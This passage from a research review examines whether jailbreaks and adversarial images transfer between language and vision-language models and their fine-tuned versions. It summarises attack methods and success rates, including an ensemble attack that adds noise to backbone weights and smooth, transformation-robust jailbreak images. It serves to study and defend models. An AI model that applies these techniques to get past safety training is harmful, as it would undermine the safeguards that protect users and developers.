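After the step, the protected model is still a reordered copy of the unprotected one, and it remains so after every later step if both are trained on the same data in the same order. This also holds for Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, because Adam handles each weight separately. Apart from rounding errors, the two fine-tuned models would have the same hidden states between layers and give the same answers, so the same jailbreaks would work on both.

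Any real effect should therefore come from the other change, which rescales the numbers inside each attention head. This also cancels out at first, but not during training. Suppose a model uses two weights, a and b, only through their product. Replacing them with ca and b/c leaves the product the same. But under ordinary gradient descent, the first weight now moves 1/c² as far as before, relative to its size, and the second moves c² times as far. With Adam, the factors are about 1/c and c.

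So the rescaling acts like a random set of learning rates, which could move the fine-tuned model in a different direction. It's still surprising that this would reduce transfer by two-thirds, when changing the overall learning rate had so little effect on Llama 2 7B.

Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning began from a damaged model and partly repaired it. This would have happened if the researchers drew every scale independently. All eight models track word order by rotating pairs of numbers inside each attention head. If the developer scales the two numbers in a pair differently, the changes no longer cancel and the model's answers change immediately. The paper's formulas leave out this rotation. The finished models were not badly damaged, since accuracy on school mathematics was 29.3% with the defence and 28.3% without it. The share of valid Python code fell slightly, from 83.1%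 to 80.0% on one programming dataset.

The appendix doesn't settle which explanation is right, because it never tests the two changes separately. It tests an attacker who guesses the secret changes at random and fine-tunes a copy. The best of ten guesses gave an average transfer rate of 29.9%, so different random changes apparently led to models with different weaknesses. But it doesn't test direct attacks on the protected models, which might still be just as easy to break with prompts made for them.

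Two checks would help. Before any fine-tuning, every prompt that works on the released model should also work on the protected copy, unless the changes have altered its answers. A model fine-tuned after reordering alone should be exactly as vulnerable as an unprotected one. If it isn't, the code probably has an error.

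## Where does the comparison between image models and language models fail?

The comparison fails mainly because an attack on an image classifier usually succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, while a jailbreak of a language model has to produce a particular kind of answer. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. An image made to jailbreak one of these models rarely worked on another, even when both had the same vision backbone. In contrast, the same image can often fool classifiers that share a backbone.

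| | Image classifier | Text-only language model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | pixel values, by small amounts | whole tokens |
| What counts as success | usually any wrong label | a harmful answer |
| Output layer after fine-tuning | replaced | usually kept |
| Source of the behaviour under attack | pretraining and the new head | mostly safety training |

### Pixels and tokens

An attacker can change pixel values in small steps but can't change text that way, because a language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The attacker can use the gradient to pick replacement tokens to try, but still has to test them.

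Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested the text attacks of the time on GPT-2, an early language model, using cases where a brute-force search had already found text that produced a chosen output. The better of two automated attacks solved only 11.1% of the cases, and 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. Attacking through images was far easier. The same researchers altered images to make every vision-language model they tried produce toxic phrases of their choice, with a 100% success rate.

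Researchers conjectured that better attacks would work on text as well as images, and GCG appeared soon afterwards. A text attack may therefore fail because its search was too weak to find an adversarial prompt, even though one exists. Low transfer rates for text may also be due to weak search.

### One label or a whole answer

Language models should be easier to attack in one respect. A public image classifier and the private model fine-tuned from it have different labels, which an attacker has to work around. A language model outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary, and fine-tuning normally keeps that vocabulary, so the attacker can aim for the same words on both models.

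An attack on an image classifier only has to cause one wrong prediction, but a language model's answer consists of many tokens. Suppose an attack gives each of the first ten tokens of a harmful answer a probability of 0.9, so that the full opening appears 35% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers each probability to 0.7, it appears less than 3% of the time. This example overstates the difficulty, since other wordings would serve the attacker just as well. Carlini and colleagues also found that a model that starts with harmful text tends to continue it without further influence from the attack.

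The behaviour under attack also has a different origin. A raw pretrained language model has learned to continue text, including the unpleasant kind, and may have no habit of refusing. Developers add refusals later, through safety training. In one of the text experiments of Carlini and colleagues, the stronger attack got toxic output from LLaMA, which had no safety training, in 61% of cases. It succeeded in only 8% on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. (Those figures are for adversarial text placed after the question. When it came before the question, the rates were 2% and 6%, so the gap depends on the set-up.)

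Asking whether a jailbreak transfers from a raw pretrained model that would have complied anyway therefore makes little sense. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every base model the same safety training before testing it. Later fine-tuning can also weaken refusals without an attack, so researchers need to know how often the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers to plain requests.

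### The vision-language counterexample

Most of the models Schaeffer and colleagues studied have three parts. A vision backbone turns the image into features, a small network called the connector converts these into vectors, and a language model processes the vectors alongside the text. The researchers made images that were each meant to work with many harmful requests, letting the pixels take any value, and tested each image on requests they had not used to make it. Another language model judged whether each answer was both harmful and useful to someone with bad intentions.

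Each image made with one model worked on that model but had little or no effect on the others, even those with the same vision backbone or language model. Images made with eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

The jailbreak's failure to transfer is most puzzling when two models share a vision backbone. In the training recipes that the paper describes, the developer trains the connector and the language model but leaves the vision backbone unchanged, so two such models with the same backbone compute exactly the same features from the same image. Attacks on classifiers transfer most easily in this case.

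Transfer partly succeeded in two settings, both between very closely related models. In the first, the models started from identical weights, including the connector, and trained on the same data, but the targets also trained on extra data. In the second, the target was the source model after more training. The table gives approximate scores for harmful and useful answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

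| Target | Without the jailbreak | With the transferred jailbreak | Score of the attacked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same starting weights, extra data | 15 | 40–60 | 87.5 |
| Same model after three passes through the data, not one | 30 | 40 | 87.5 |

Assuming the attacked model had the same starting score as the targets, between a third and three-fifths of the effect carried over in the first setting, and only about a sixth in the second. Transfer was better after 1.25 or 1.5 training passes than after two or three, so it weakened as training moved the model away from the attacked version. Of these experiments, this one is closest to attacking a released model and then trying the same image on its fine-tuned version.

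A third pair of related models showed no transfer. Both again started from the same weights, but one had its connector trained alone before the connector and language model were trained together. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that its joint training therefore started from a different connector, and they infer that how image features enter the language model is critical. Even an image made using eight closely related models failed on the model with the extra training stage, although the same approach scored close to the maximum against the other related models.

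They also suggest that images give the attacker too much freedom. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible versions. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the exponent is about 1.9 million. With so much choice, the search may settle on an image that depends on accidental details of one model. This would explain why breaking eight models took no more steps than breaking one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial perturbations often transfer between classifiers even when the attacker has a lot of freedom. With a budget of 8/255 on an ordinary ImageNet photograph, for example, the exponent is still about 185,000.

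The researchers do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and say a different optimisation method might have changed the findings.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. Attacks on a model's input can transfer, they propose, while attacks on its internal representation do not, unless the two models represent things in closely matching ways. (The paper shares two authors with the study it tries to explain.)

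The theory starts with a network whose score is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its list of features and w its list of weights. A second network has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible table of numbers. The two always give the same score, because Q cancels:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Any change to the input therefore changes both scores equally. But if an attacker adds a list of numbers v directly to the features, the first score changes by w · v and the second by w · (Qv), and these two amounts can be completely different.

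Suppose the first network has features (5, 1) and weights (1, 0), so its score is 5. The second network stores the same features in the opposite order, as (1, 5), with weights (0, 1), so its score is also 5. If an altered image lowers the 5 to a 2, both scores fall to 2. If the attacker instead subtracts 3 from the first number in each feature list, the first network's score falls to 2 and the second's stays at 5.

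Now let Q be a random rotation, and let v be the most damaging change of a given length for the first network. The share of the damage that carries over is equally likely to be positive or negative, and for H features its average size is about

√(2 / (πH))

With 4,096 features, that is just over 1%.

The first half of the theory is true by construction, since its two networks compute the same function. Real networks don't, and they are especially likely to disagree on adversarial inputs. The theory therefore shows that attacks on inputs can transfer, but not that they will. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation.

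Their experiments are more informative. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random seeds and looked for a single perturbation that would move 20 images of one class into another chosen class. Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other networks. Perturbations added directly to a hidden layer mostly failed on the other networks, with occasional success at the first layer. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget would allow plainly visible changes, and part of the pixel result may come from visible content that any network would recognise.

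The language model experiments used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that the attacker inserts where the model would normally receive the vectors for its first tokens. Soft prompts made to jailbreak one model rarely worked on separately developed models of the same width.

They then fine-tuned one small Llama 3 model on three datasets for up to 800 steps and saved 13 versions, including the original. This time soft prompts transferred consistently, and many worked as well on another version as on the one they were made for. This result is the paper's most direct evidence about inheritance through fine-tuning. However, the training was short, and an attacker who can only type text cannot submit a soft prompt.

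The researchers also measured how similar the models' hidden states were. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 between fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 between independent models. CKA was less useful because it also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. This makes sense because CKA ignores rotations, and in the theory a rotation is what makes these attacks fail.

### Where an image fits in the scheme

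Many attacks on pretrained vision models, such as Ban and Dong's, compute their loss on the features but change only the pixels. In this scheme they are attacks on the input, so the theory does not predict that they will fail.

An adversarial image given to a vision-language model is harder to classify as an attack on the input or on the representation. The image is an input to the whole system, but the language model receives it as vectors from the connector, which are not limited to the vectors of real tokens. Gupta and colleagues argue that the image therefore attacks the language model's representation, much as a soft prompt does.

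Three of their results support this:

- Jailbreaks made of text did transfer between the same kinds of vision-language model. Success on the other models ranged from 0 to 100%, and seemed higher when the language model was the same. The choice of vision backbone made little difference.
- Just after the connector, no two models represented ordinary images in a similar way. By the last layer, models with the same language model did.
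- When the researchers skipped the connector and optimised the vectors that the language model receives, the attacks transferred.

The evidence fits the earlier failure of transfer between models with differently trained connectors. Calling the image a "representation attack" explains less, because the paper's theory counts changing pixels as an attack on the input. Such an attack would transfer perfectly if the two systems computed the same function. The jailbreaks fail to transfer because the systems process these images differently, and the mismatch after the connector may well be why.

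This account also covers only models with a separate connector. Gupta and colleagues say that most of the largest commercial models learn from images and text together from the start. They did not test any of these, but they cite work by Rando and colleagues that also found poor transfer between a few models of this type.

### Spoiling an answer and steering it

Steering a model towards one particular behaviour is harder than making it answer wrongly, for the same reason that targeted attacks on classifiers are harder than untargeted ones. A rotation of the kind in the theory preserves a displacement's length but leaves almost none of it pointing in the intended direction, so most attempts at steering fail. Causing a wrong answer also becomes harder, because a random direction changes each score less than a carefully chosen one. But a long displacement may still succeed, since any wrong answer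 is enough.

Both papers measured only steering, meaning whether an attack produced the output the attacker chose. In their classifier experiment, Gupta and colleagues counted a perturbation as successful only if the second network chose the attacker's class, so changing a correct answer to some third class counted as a failure. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise did not count an image as a success if it made a model produce nonsense. Neither paper therefore contradicts the evidence that a perturbation made on a public backbone can cause errors in classifiers built from it.

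Differences in how researchers count nonsense answers may also explain a disagreement about jailbreaks. In 2024, Niu and colleagues reported image jailbreaks that transferred between vision-language models. They counted any answer as a successful jailbreak unless it began with one of a list of refusal phrases. Schaeffer and colleagues give this scoring method and the lack of a baseline as possible reasons for the conflicting results. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target model one of the published examples without any image, it produced nearly the same harmful answer. Their own models' scores also fluctuated by about 10 percentage points with no attack, while many of the differences Niu and colleagues reported were around 5 points.

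Classifiers show a similar gap between the two goals, as in the 2018 face experiment of Wang and colleagues. But steering a classifier is not always hard, and the targeted attack of Lei and colleagues usually survived fine-tuning. In that attack, the attacker can copy the features of an ordinary picture that already gets the desired answer. A jailbreak attacker lacks this option because no ordinary photograph is known to make a chat model comply with harmful requests in general.

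*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) gives some support to the idea that spoiling is simpler. It describes an attack computed on the vision backbone alone, with no gradients through the language model, and leaves transfer between architectures to future work.

Attacks that spoil a vision backbone's features have limits too. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) finds that different backbones rely on different regions of the same image, so a perturbation made for one may miss the regions another relies on. The regions a backbone emphasises can also differ from those the full model uses to write its answer, so an attack on features may leave the answer intact even when the backbone is shared.

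### Image jailbreaks that do transfer

In *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the most relevant case, transfer from a public vision-language model to its own fine-tuned versions. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2-VL in four ways, from training the language model alone to training every part. Ordinary image jailbreaks made on the public model rarely transferred. An adapted attack transferred more than 86.5% of the time, even against versions fine-tuned for safety.

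The adapted attack adds random noise to the vision backbone's weights while it optimises the image, so that the image does not depend on their exact values. Xia and colleagues had a similar idea for SAM. The adapted attack also uses guiding text, so the image may not account for all of its success.

The study tries to separate steering from a general loss of refusals. It counts an attack as successful only if the model gives the attacker's target opening words and no refusal phrase. A second measure counts every answer that is not a refusal, because fine-tuning might have weakened refusals even without an attack. The distinction is useful, but a model can give the target opening and then say nothing harmful. On a separate set of prompts designed to draw out toxic text, the toxicity rate was about 49.5%.

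*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and reports that an image made on only one model can transfer to separately developed models. The method restricts the image to smooth patterns that survive rotation, resizing and movement, and it rewards any answer with the right meaning instead of one exact wording. The restrictions fit the suggestion that images normally give an attacker too much freedom. The looser goal gives the attacker less precise control over the model's answer.

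Given these results, we can't assume that the transfer failures Schaeffer and colleagues reported apply to vision-language models in general. Cui and colleagues also find that earlier methods transfer poorly, so the results don't show that the older kind of image jailbreak transfers. The new images tend to contain recognisable structures such as letters and shapes, which separately trained backbones may represent in similar ways. Such an image could work on a fine-tuned model without exploiting anything specific to the model it came from.
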